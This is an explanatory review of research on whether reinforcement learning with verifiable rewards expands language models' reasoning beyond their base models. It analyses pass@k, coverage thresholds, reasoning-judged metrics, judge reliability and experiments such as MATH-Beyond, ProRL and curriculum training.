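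Faulty reasoning can produce a correct final answer, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved, those with success rates above 0 but below 5%. On GSM8K, each model had 25 such problems. The base model produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of its 25, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On AIME24, the base model did so for 5 of 6 problems, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain most of the base model's rare successes on GSM8K, but six AIME problems are too few to conclude much about competition maths.

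### Longer training and other algorithms

To see whether the choice of algorithm mattered, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection, and kept another 821 for testing. They also tracked the GRPO run as training continued. All figures are percentages.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
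|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the test problems, where pass@256 fell by more than 4. The extra training mostly made the model more reliable on problems it had practised, while reducing the share of test problems it could solve within 256 attempts.

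The comparison of six algorithms is less clear-cut than the crossing curves. On the test problems, pass@256 ranged from 67.0 for DAPO to 69.7 for Reinforce++, against 69.1 for the base model. PPO and RLOO both reached 69.2. On MATH500, all six finished above the base model's 96.2, by between 0.2 and 1.2 points. The project page by Yue and colleagues describes base models catching up "without exception" and eventually surpassing the trained ones, which overstates these results. The differences are also small enough to be noise. If 80 of the 821 test problems had an even chance of being solved within 256 attempts, repeating the sampling would typically move a score by about half a point. Most of these runs show no clear change in coverage.

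Yue and colleagues also define a *sampling-efficiency gap*, the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. If the gap were zero, the trained model would solve as many problems in one attempt as the base model does in 256. For all six algorithms, the gap on the test problems was above 40 points, so RLVR had made only a modest part of the base model's occasional successes reliable. The gap is a useful measure of how much room for improvement remains, but it can't be evidence for a ceiling because it assumes that the base model's pass@256 is the upper bound. Choosing a larger k would also widen the gap without any change in either model.

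Yue and colleagues credit the wider coverage of the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to new reasoning patterns from its teacher. That result is also a control for the study, because it shows that pass@k at large k can detect an expansion. The lack of one after RLVR is therefore informative.

### What the experiments support

The experiments support a limited claim about a pretraining ceiling. These RLVR recipes, applied to these checkpoints, did not clearly increase coverage at 128 to 1,024 attempts, and further training with one of the recipes reduced it.

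Many readers have drawn a stronger conclusion, that reinforcement learning cannot extend a model's capability beyond that of its base model. The machine learning conference NeurIPS (2025) made the study a runner-up for its best paper award, and the selection committee wrote that "RLVR optimizes within, rather than beyond, the base distribution". Asked whether they claim that reinforcement learning can't incentivise reasoning beyond the base model, Yue and colleagues answer that they are "not making such a strong claim", and they leave open that larger models and more data could change the outcome. Their own wording encourages the stronger reading, though, because the same page describes the results as "proving" that RLVR improves sampling efficiency and not reasoning capacity.

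The amount of exploration in these runs is one reason to prefer the limited claim. Each step of the Omni-MATH training used 128 problems and eight answers per problem, so 450 steps gave about 230 attempts at each of the 2,000 training problems. An evaluation at k = 256 gives the base model slightly more attempts at a problem than the entire training run did. If the base model fails all 256, the training run was unlikely to produce a correct answer either, so it is unsurprising that the trained model didn't learn to solve many such problems.

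Yue and colleagues' own estimates suggest that larger runs should behave differently. They say that reinforcement learning with millions of samples might find a correct answer that the base model gives once in 10,000 or 100,000 attempts, but is extremely unlikely to find one at odds of 1 in 10¹⁰. A base model with p = 10⁻⁴ solves the problem within 1,024 attempts only about 10% of the time. A run that found and reinforced such successes would produce a model that passes at k = 1,024 where its base model usually fails. If their estimate is right, the ceiling at that budget results from the size of current training runs.

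Average scores also don't show which problems a model solves. A trained model could solve five new problems, fail twenty that it used to solve, and have a lower pass@k, even though the five new solutions contradict the claim that training never adds a solvable problem. Yue and colleagues published some of the lists of solved problems needed to check this claim. On AIME24, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of LiveCodeBench problems, the starting checkpoint solved 23 and CodeR1-Zero solved 20, including problem 430, which the starting checkpoint had missed.

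One such problem is weak evidence, because if both models had p = 0.002 on it and each made 1,024 attempts, there would be an 11% chance that only the trained model solved it. A convincing counterexample needs a fresh set of samples from both models, or a p so high after training that chance can't account for the difference. The AIME24 result is also weak evidence about other problems. The two models differ on only four problems, and if each difference were equally likely to favor either model, all four would favor the same one an eighth of the time.

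### Fixed k and free k

With k fixed in advance, pass@k avoids the problems of bare support. A model can fail the test, an untrained model will fail it wherever answers are hard to guess, and an evaluator can run the test before any fine-tuning. A single well-measured training run could refute the claim that RLVR can't raise a checkpoint's pass@1,024 on a given benchmark.

The claim loses this property if k can grow after the results are in. For any p above zero, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ approaches 1 as k increases, so "solvable for some k" means only that p is above zero, a condition every model meets. If only the trained model solves a problem, a defender of the claim can always reply that the base model would have solved it with more attempts.

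*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that, after RLVR, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved AIME24 problems that the original checkpoint, which was already distilled, had failed in all 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues identified four such problems and gave the original checkpoint more attempts. It solved three of them within 1,024 attempts and the fourth after 5,120.

Their reply is good evidence about p. Sixty-four failures show only that p is below about 0.05, and the extra samples showed that the checkpoint could sometimes solve each of the four problems. Whether the reply defends a ceiling depends on the budget. At k = 64 all four problems count against the claim, at k = 1,024 one does, and at k = 5,120 none do. A defender can adopt 5,120 as the budget, but then has to keep it for the next set of problems and give the trained model 5,120 attempts too.

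*AceReason-Nemotron* also reports that its 7B model stayed about 10% ahead of the same distilled checkpoint on recent LiveCodeBench coding problems at every k from 1 to 1,024. For that checkpoint and benchmark, this contradicts a ceiling claim that fixes k anywhere in that range.

Statistical extrapolation can't solve the problem with leaving k unspecified. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates pass@k at large k by assuming that the values of p across a benchmark follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fitting that curve to the observed counts. This is a sensible way to predict the result of a sampling run too large to carry out. But a beta distribution places no problems at exactly p = 0, so choosing it assumes that every problem is solvable, and the predicted pass@k approaches 100% as k grows, regardless of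 the data.

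## How can lucky answers be told from skill?

If a maths problem has few possible answers, a model can pass it within k attempts without solving it. A program that ignores the problem and picks one of m possible answers at random has p = 1/m, so its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 1/m)ᵏ

| Possible answers | 1 attempt | 128 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (multiple choice) | 25% | Almost exactly 100% | Almost exactly 100% |
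| 30 | 3% | 99% | Almost exactly 100% |
| 1,000 (AIME, integers from 0 to 999) | 0.1% | 12% | 64% |

With 1,024 attempts per problem, random guessing would solve about 19 of the 30 problems in a year's AIME, close to the 23 and 19 that Qwen2.5-7B and its RLVR-trained version solved on AIME24. Totals this close to the guessing baseline don't by themselves show that either model reasoned its way to the answers, although the models don't pick integers uniformly as the baseline assumes.

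Yue and colleagues tried to remove the guessable problems. They prompted Qwen2.5-7B to answer the AIME24 questions directly, without reasoning, and dropped those it occasionally got right (less than about 5% of the time). On the 18 remaining questions, the pass@k curves looked much the same as before. But the filter only catches blind guesses, and a model can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

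Code that must pass unit tests is much harder to guess. Even if a task only asks for yes or no, a program that outputs random answers passes all 20 test cases about once in a million attempts, so it has about a 0.1% chance of passing at least once in 1,024 attempts. With ten test cases that chance is 63%, so the protection depends on having enough tests. Formal proofs are safer still. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* that formal proofs avoid right answers with wrong reasoning, because a proof checker such as Lean verifies the argument itself.

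### Requiring a minimum success rate

One way to discount luck is to require more than one success. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi and colleagues define *Cover@τ* as the share of problems that a model solves with probability at least τ per attempt. For the hypothetical checkpoint with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.002, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁴⁰ on its four problems, Cover@0.001 is 50%, Cover@0.2 is 25% and Cover@0.8 is zero.

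Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ. The derivative of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ with respect to p is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, so for a single problem

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ = ∫₀ᵖ k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ dτ

The integral runs over exactly those thresholds that the problem clears. Averaging over problems therefore gives

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ · Cover@τ dτ

The weights k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ form a Beta(1, k) distribution. At k = 1 they are equal, and the average is pass@1. Pass@1,024 is almost entirely a measure of rare successes, because 99% of the weight lies on thresholds below 0.0045 and only about 10⁻⁹⁹ lies on thresholds above 0.2.

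Dragoi and colleagues tested several RLVR algorithms on OMEGA, a collection of computer-generated maths problems. Their starting checkpoint, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had already been through post-training. On a set of probability problems with only 30 possible answers, it reached a pass@k of 1 after 8,192 attempts, as a random guesser would have. They also measured Cover@τ on problems that differed systematically from the training problems, and reported it as a percentage averaged over five tasks.

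| Model | Pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 8.3 | 14.9 | 1.1 |
| After GRPO | 17.9 | 22.7 | 12.0 |
| After KL-Cov, a variant designed to preserve varied output | 28.3 | 33.6 | 23.3 |

RLVR greatly increased the share of problems that the model solved reliably, but this improvement isn't guaranteed. On Reasoning Gym, another collection of generated problems, a variant that rewards unlikely correct solutions lowered Cover@0.8 from 39.7% to 34.0%.

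The evaluator chooses τ, and a high value makes a ceiling easy to break. Suppose training raises p on a problem from 0.3 to 0.9. At τ = 0.8 this counts as a newly covered problem, although hardly anyone would say the starting checkpoint couldn't solve it. A ceiling claim at τ = 0.8 therefore fails whenever training makes a model more reliable, and both sides of the dispute already accept that RLVR does this.

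Dragoi and colleagues report results at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8, while *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) uses 0.10 as its main threshold. The latter also notes that with k samples, any threshold τ up to 1/k requires only one correct answer, so a single lucky answer can still pass.

A threshold based on the guessing rate would be less arbitrary. On an AIME problem, a uniform guesser gets five or more answers right in 1,024 attempts only 0.4% of the time. Requiring five correct answers, or τ of about 0.005, would therefore exclude most lucky guesses and still count successes that are rare but repeatable.

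### Requiring correct reasoning

A model can repeatedly give the right answer with bad reasoning. On one AIME 2025 problem, the base model Qwen2.5-32B gave the right answer in 160 of 1,024 samples, but a model acting as judge approved the reasoning in none of them. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that excludes such cases, *CoT-pass@k*, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. It uses the same formula as pass@k but counts a sample as correct only if both the final answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, are right.

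Checking that much reasoning by hand would be impractical, so Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, as the judge. They prompted it to look for calculation errors, invalid logic, misused concepts and missing steps, even where the final answer was correct, and to finish with yes or no. The judge assessed each solution three times, and they report results for solutions approved at least once, at least twice and all three times. They also read some of the rejected solutions, concentrating on problems where a model had a few correct answers but no approved reasoning.

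They mainly compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with the trained model DAPO-32B, a pair Yue and colleagues had also tested. When they graded only the final answers, the base model caught up as k grew. Under CoT-pass@k, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. When they repeated the grading with a larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, the base model had at least one approved solution on 15 of the 30 problems from 2024, and the trained model on 23. For 2025, the counts were 9 and 23.

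The gap was smaller on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model already solved most problems with sound reasoning within a few attempts. It was absent on Minerva, which includes many physics questions unlike those in the training data.

Wen and colleagues used ordinary pass@k for code, because the tests already make guessing difficult. They confirmed that AceReason-Nemotron-7B outperformed the distilled checkpoint it was trained from, and found this lead on most of the six versions of LiveCodeBench they tried. Skywork-OR1-7B, trained from the same checkpoint, also stayed ahead of it on the latest version, and at large k its advantage came entirely from the medium and hard problems. In maths, a Skywork model trained from that checkpoint had no clear lead at large k, even under CoT-pass@k.

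Wen and colleagues conclude from the AIME and coding results that RLVR extends what a model can do. They also offer a theorem on how rewarding answers alone could improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer and β the chance that flawed reasoning does, and assume that α is larger. If a fraction q of the samples contain correct reasoning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average scores that GRPO gives in a large group are

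(1 − q)(α − β)/σ for correct reasoning, and −q(α − β)/σ for flawed reasoning.

With α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and q = 0.2, these are about +1.46 and −0.36, so the update favours sound reasoning even though the verifier checks only the answers. But if q is zero, there is no correct reasoning to reinforce. The theorem therefore explains how RLVR could amplify reasoning that a model already produces, which is compatible with a ceiling. It also covers only the training problems, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, so the case against a ceiling depends on the experiments.

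One of those experiments depends less on the judge. In it, fine-tuning the base model on DAPO-32B's solutions to its training problems raised the base model's pass@1 on AIME nearly to DAPO-32B's, while fine-tuning on the base model's own solutions helped only a little. Even DAPO-32B solutions that the judge had marked as flawed produced substantial gains, so the trained model's reasoning seems to be better in ways that the judge's yes-or-no verdicts don't measure.

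### How reliable is the judge?

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested the judging step by damaging solutions. They edited each of 720 correct solutions in several ways and gave every version to three judges, including the original 8B model. The table shows the percentage of solutions each judge approved.

| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Original judge |
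|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93 | 98 | 90 |
| One number changed mid-solution | 93 | 98 | 92 |
| Only the final answer changed | 18 | 34 | 71 |
| Final answer changed consistently throughout | 25 | 54 | 62 |

Changing a number in the middle of the reasoning had no measurable effect on any judge. The two larger judges mostly checked whether the reasoning agreed with the answer, and the original judge approved most wrong answers too. The edits were small, and a lenient reader might dismiss some as slips, but the results show that a judge's approval is weak evidence of sound reasoning.

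CoT-pass@k can also reintroduce luck through the judge, because mistaken approvals accumulate. If a judge wrongly approves 1% of flawed solutions, a model with 483 correct but badly reasoned answers to a problem has a 99% chance of at least one approval, while a model with one such answer has a 1% chance. This favours the trained model, which gets more answers right. On one AIME 2024 problem, DAPO-32B gave 483 correct answers and gpt-oss-120b approved one of them.

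Wen and colleagues' AIME result survives this objection, at least partly. If a problem needs five approved solutions to count instead of one, the trained model still leads by 20 problems to 11 on AIME 2024 and by 17 to 8 on AIME 2025. On six of the 2025 problems, gpt-oss-120b approved more than 70% of the trained model's correct answers, over 100 each, and none of the base model's. On four of those six, the base model had found the right answer once in 1,024 attempts, as often as uniform guessing would.

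The judges do reject many solutions from older models. Taşaltı and colleagues found that Qwen3.6 approved 62% of the correct answers from Qwen2.5 models and 95% of those from newer models. At k = 64, the difference between pass@k and CoT-pass@k averaged 19.7 points for the older models and 4.1 for the newer ones. CoT-pass@k can therefore separate models whose errors are obvious, but it adds little for current models.

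Human graders could tell lucky answers from skill, but they have read few solutions. Yue and colleagues checked by hand Qwen2.5-7B's solutions to six hard AIME 2024 problems and found valid reasoning on five. In Wen and colleagues' data, Qwen2.5-32B solved 17 AIME 2024 problems less than 5% of the time, and gpt-oss-120b, used as a grader, approved a solution to only 7 of them. The two samples aren't directly comparable, because Yue and colleagues had removed the guessable problems and were testing a smaller model.

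The graders may also have applied different standards. Yue and colleagues print one base-model solution as a correct example, although it makes two arithmetic mistakes after setting up the right equation. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and uses 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the final answer of 73 is right. A grader checking whether the model found the right method might accept this solution, but Wen and colleagues instruct their judge to look for exactly this kind of error. Wang and colleagues, whose human graders also treated offsetting calculation errors as flaws, found that correct answers with faulty reasoning inflated pass@k more than they inflated best-of-n scores.

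### The same samples under different measures

Wen and colleagues published the number of correct and approved answers for every AIME problem, so each measure can use the same 1,024 samples per problem. The table counts problems out of 30, with gpt-oss-120b as the judge.

| A problem counts if the model has | 2024, base model | 2024, after RLVR | 2025, base model | 2025, after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
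| At least 1 correct answer | 26 | 27 | 23 | 26 |
| At least 5 correct answers | 19 | 25 | 16 | 22 |
| At least 20% correct answers | 5 | 21 | 2 | 14 |
| At least 80% correct answers | 0 | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| At least 1 correct answer with approved reasoning | 15 | 23 | 9 | 23 |

If one correct answer is enough to count a problem as solved, the totals are close enough to be consistent with a ceiling. If five are required, the trained model solves six more problems in both years. This test needs no judge, and its threshold is low enough to count rare successes. The six-problem lead is therefore better evidence against a ceiling than the much larger gaps at 20% and 80%, which mostly reflect improved reliability.

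Individual problems provide even clearer evidence. On the last problem of the first AIME 2024 paper, the base model gave no correct answers in 1,024 attempts and the trained model gave 1,010. The difference is too large to be chance, and it contradicts the claim that RLVR never makes a new problem solvable within 1,024 attempts. Yet the judge approved only 48 of the 1,010 solutions, so the trained model may have learned a shortcut to the answer or seen it in training. On a 2025 problem, the base model again had no correct answers and the trained model had 108, of which the judge approved one. The trained model is less likely to have seen that answer in training, because the competition took place after the base model's training data ended.

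## Has further training passed the base model's sampling limit?

Researchers test the ceiling claim directly by collecting problems that a starting checkpoint fails on every attempt, training it further, and counting how many of those problems it then solves. With RLVR alone, the trained model solves few new problems at large k, but it can solve many when training also supplies worked solutions or partial credit.

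### Problems chosen because models fail them

Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, built a benchmark for this purpose. They started with 53,682 maths problems from two public training sets and kept 34,515 that had integer answers and were easy to grade. They dropped every problem that a distilled 7B model solved within 16 attempts and took a random sample of the rest. They then kept only problems for which o4-mini-high or GPT-5-Mini reproduced the listed answer, to avoid counting a problem as hard when its listed answer was wrong.

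Removing duplicates of standard benchmarks left 184 problems. Each of 21 models, with up to 8 billion parameters, attempted every problem 1,024 times. For 181 of the problems, at least one model failed every attempt. For 41, all eleven starting checkpoints (nine base models and two distilled models) failed every attempt. The problems aren't especially hard for people, with a median difficulty of 4 on a ten-point scale.

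| Starting checkpoint | Trained model | Method | Problems the checkpoint failed | Share the trained model solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR | RLVR | 115 | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL v1 | RLVR | 115 | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL v2 | RLVR | 115 | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Skywork-OR1 | RLVR | 99 | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 59% |
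| Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 66% |

Taken literally, every row contradicts a ceiling at k = 1,024, but the smaller shares may partly reflect how the problems were selected. If a checkpoint has a 0.0005 probability of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 60% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts, which puts the problem on its list, and then a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 fresh attempts. A second run of the untrained checkpoint would therefore solve some of the listed problems too. The reported shares treat its score on those problems as zero, so 5% to 10% may not be much more than a rerun would give.

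The Qwen3 shares are far too large for this explanation. Mayilvahanan and colleagues note that the distilled and RLVR models differ in too many ways for a fair comparison. Still, the distilled models show that base models of this size can learn to solve most of these problems from a stronger model's written solutions. The RLVR models could therefore probably have learned good solutions but failed to find them by themselves during training.

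### Gains and losses

Wu and colleagues gave each RLVR model and its starting checkpoint the same questions in maths, science, coding, logic and factual recall, and counted both gains and losses. For the models below, they drew 4,096 or 8,192 samples per question in maths, 1,024 to 16,384 for Reasoning Gym puzzles, and 1,024 or 2,048 for the rest.

| Trained model | Both solve | Only the trained model solves | Only the checkpoint solves | Neither solves |
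|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. If training had changed nothing, sampling noise would produce roughly equal numbers of gains and losses, so ProRL v2's 175 losses and 48 gains are good evidence that its coverage shrank. Some of the 48 gains may still be real, and any real gain is evidence against a ceiling at that budget.

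Of those 48 questions, 39 were outside maths, mostly because the checkpoint left few maths questions unsolved. Among the questions that the checkpoint had failed, ProRL v2 solved 9 of the 136 in maths (7%) and 39 of the 705 outside it (6%). Both shares are close to its 10% on *MATH-Beyond*.

Wu and colleagues also show that post-training doesn't have to shrink coverage. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with the RLVR algorithm DAPO, and gave each model 256 attempts per question. On the Minerva benchmark, fine-tuning gained 28 questions and lost 18, while DAPO gained 12 and lost 34.

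Zhou reduced the losses within RLVR itself. When none of eight base-model samples solves a training problem, Zhou's method holds the model close to its original behaviour on that problem. Across three training runs, it beat ordinary GRPO both on single attempts and at large k. The method protects rare solutions the base model already has, and Zhou doesn't claim it finds new ones.

### Where the extra accuracy comes from

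A model's score can rise because it finishes more of its answers before the token limit, because more of its finished answers are right, or because it solves problems that were previously out of reach. Yang calls these three parts *finishing*, *reliability* and *reach*. If f is the share of answers that finish and a is the accuracy of the finished ones, the score is f × a, and the first two parts are

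finishing = (f after − f before) × a after

reliability = f before × (a after − a before)

Suppose training raises the finishing rate f from 60% to 90% and reliability a from 70% to 75%. The score then rises from 42% to 67.5%. Finishing accounts for 22.5 points of the gain and reliability for 3.

Yang measures reach separately. A problem is unsolved for a model if the model finishes all eight sampled answers and gets every one wrong. Reach is the trained model's score on problems the checkpoint left unsolved, minus the checkpoint's score on problems the trained model left unsolved. Both scores are shares of the whole test set. The subtraction corrects for chance misses.

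Across 20 RLVR models, reach was at most 2.1 percentage points on each of two physics sets and two maths sets. Under limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing more answers within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in scores. Sixteen of the models were trained with limits long enough for their checkpoints to finish nearly every answer. At those limits, they gained an average of 3.2 points on physics from reliability and 0.2 from finishing.

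Eight failures is a very weak standard for calling a problem unsolved, since a model with p = 0.3 fails eight times in a row 6% of the time. Such a weak standard should make reach easy to find, which makes the low figures more striking. But the measure can also miss real gains, because newly solved problems are offset by ones the model no longer solves, and a problem doesn't count as unsolved if the checkpoint left even one answer unfinished. When Yang rechecked 16 models, counting unfinished answers as failures, ProRL v2's reach on physics rose to 6.7 points at its training limit of 8,000 tokens. The other models stayed below 2 points.

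Yang also followed up on 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. Yang gave the checkpoint 56 more attempts in each of 121 cases, and it solved 87 of the problems. Many of the trained model's remaining wins disappeared when Yang sampled both models again, or depended on the format of the answer. Only 5 of the 144 wins held up.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result on easier problems. Before RLVR, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B missed 29 GSM8K problems when it always chose the most likely token. It solved them after RLVR, but the base model also solved all 29 within 64 samples. This is weak evidence for a ceiling, because the base model was already right on 23.5% of single attempts at these problems.

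### Longer training

ProRL, NVIDIA's recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning, is the usual counterexample to the ceiling claim. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), the company's report on it, lists gains over DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B of 54.8% on logic puzzles, 25.1% on science and engineering questions, 14.7% on maths and 13.9% on coding. These gains in average scores don't show whether the original model could have found the same answers with more attempts.

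Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, tested this on Reasoning Gym, and the results varied by task. In one hard graph-colouring task, ProRL answered 96% of questions correctly on a single attempt, against 12% for the checkpoint it was trained from, but both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. In a task about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% on a single attempt and the checkpoint 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the checkpoint scored 40% and ProRL 30%. On three other tasks, including a second graph-colouring task, ProRL stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts tested.

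Those three tasks are the best evidence that ProRL passed its starting checkpoint's limit. There is less evidence that longer training keeps extending the limit. On *MATH-Beyond*, the extra training between v1 and v2 added two problems out of 115. Yang found almost no correlation between the number of training steps and reach across 16 models. However, ProRL v2, which trained for 3,000 steps, produced two of the five physics wins that held up.

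The checkpoint in all these tests was a distilled model. Where ProRL passed the distilled model's limit, it probably passed the original base model's limit too, but these comparisons do not establish this, because distillation may also have removed some of the base model's rare solutions.

### When no attempt succeeds

The largest expansions come from methods that give the model something to learn from even when every sampled answer fails.

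In each training round in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the researchers sampled a model 256 times on its training problems to find the ones at or just beyond its limit. A teacher model wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on them before running ordinary GRPO. After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 points higher than at the starting checkpoints, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

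The starting checkpoints failed 538 test problems, counting each model separately. The trained models solved 226 of these but failed 38 that the checkpoints had solved. The count of 86 failures for the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct checkpoint looks wrong, because its pass@256 scores imply 53. Excluding this model, the trained models solved 173 of the 452 problems that the checkpoints had failed.

Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, scored 0% on AIME 2024 and 15.2% on MATH-500 with one attempt. The smaller reasoning models Yang tested were right on 85–91% of the MATH-500 answers they finished. A tight length limit or a formatting mismatch could lower scores this much, and training that taught the model to fit the limit or format would look like new coverage.

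The results for Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary base model, are less open to this objection. With 80 teacher-written solutions over the three rounds, its pass@256 rose from 40% to 52% on AIME 2024 and from 27% to 46% on AIME 2025, or about ten more problems out of 60. If the result holds up, it contradicts the claim that post-training in general cannot pass the base model's limit at k = 256. It would not contradict a ceiling on RLVR alone, because the solutions came from another model.

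Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, used no teacher solutions. They turned Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game about sorting robots by their coloured tape, into a small programming language that no model could have seen in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the model must write a program that accepts every tape containing a given colour sequence. The starting checkpoint, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which had already been post-trained, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. These 12,800 failures put its average p below about 0.0002.

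Sun and colleagues then trained the model on 742 other puzzles from the same family in three ways:

- With a reward only for programs that passed every test case, the model learned nothing.
- With a reward for the share of test cases passed, it improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test.
- With partial credit first and the all-or-nothing reward afterwards, fewer than 1% of programs passed for about 450 steps. The rate then jumped, and the model went on to solve the whole test set.

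Each step sampled 768 programs, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would produce a correct program to reinforce about every 13 steps. Partial credit only had to raise p enough for successes to appear occasionally. The change from 0% to 100% at k = 128 is far too large to be chance. It refutes a ceiling for this task, checkpoint and budget when the methods include reinforcement learning with partial credit.

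The method failed on a harder family of puzzles, where partial credit never produced a program that passed every test. Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if those puzzles used ideas similar to the harder ones. Pattern-matching puzzles prepared the model for the harder family, but number-comparison puzzles of similar difficulty did not.

The number of attempts used to record a zero varies widely across these studies. For each number, the table shows how large p could still be, at 95% confidence, if every attempt on a single problem failed.

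| Study | Failed attempts per problem | Largest plausible p |
|---|---|---|
| Yang | 8 | 0.31 |
| Sun and colleagues | 128 | 0.023 |
| *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* | 256 | 0.012 |
| Mayilvahanan and colleagues | 1,024 | 0.0029 |
| Wu and colleagues | 1,024 to 16,384 | 0.0029 to 0.0002 |

### Joining known skills

Other experiments teach a model simple operations and then test whether it can combine them. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used functions that transform strings. If g shifts each letter forward by one and f reverses the string, then f(g("abc")) is "dcb". Yuan and colleagues conclude that models acquire new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reuses 24 of their functions and also finds that reinforcement learning after fine-tuning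 greatly improves accuracy on combinations absent from training.

*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* comes closest to testing pretraining itself. It pretrains a small transformer on an artificial grammar, using chains of simple symbol rewrites, and then trains it further with a reward for correct final answers only. The further-trained model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved, even with many more samples. The model is a toy, and the pretrained model's success rate was low but not zero. However, the whole pretraining distribution is known, and no earlier post-training complicates the comparison.

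Other studies find that a model needs more than the component skills for reinforcement learning to help. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on arithmetic in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems helped when the earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Without those examples it had no effect, even though the model could solve the individual problems. The paper describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

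*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that, across three model families, reinforcement learning on separate skills did not teach models to combine them, while training on combined tasks taught both the skills and their combination. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models trained directly with reinforcement learning on chains of four string functions stayed below 3% accuracy. Most of the improvement came from a supervised warm-up on composed examples, which reached about 40%. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to about 50% with half the token budget of the direct run.

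The type of task also matters. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate maths skills often exceeded 69% on those skills but did poorly on problems that combined them, and they stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. Sun and colleagues got better results with programs that simulate bouncing balls. After practising features such as gravity and moving walls separately, their model solved 60–70% of problems that combined them, up from near zero. They suggest that coding skills are easier to combine because a program can merge two modules without a new idea. However, their model also stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

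### Twenty steps at even odds

Training could make a task feasible that a base model would almost never complete by sampling, even if it teaches the model no new step. Suppose a task takes twenty steps, any one mistake ruins the answer, and mistakes are independent. A base model that gets each step right half the time completes the task with probability 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million.

| Success rate per step | p for the whole task | Chance of a success in 1,024 attempts |
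|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10⁻⁴⁰ | About one in 10³⁷ |
| 50% | One in a million | 0.1% |
| 80% | 1.2% | Almost exactly 100% |
| 95% | 36% | Almost exactly 100% |

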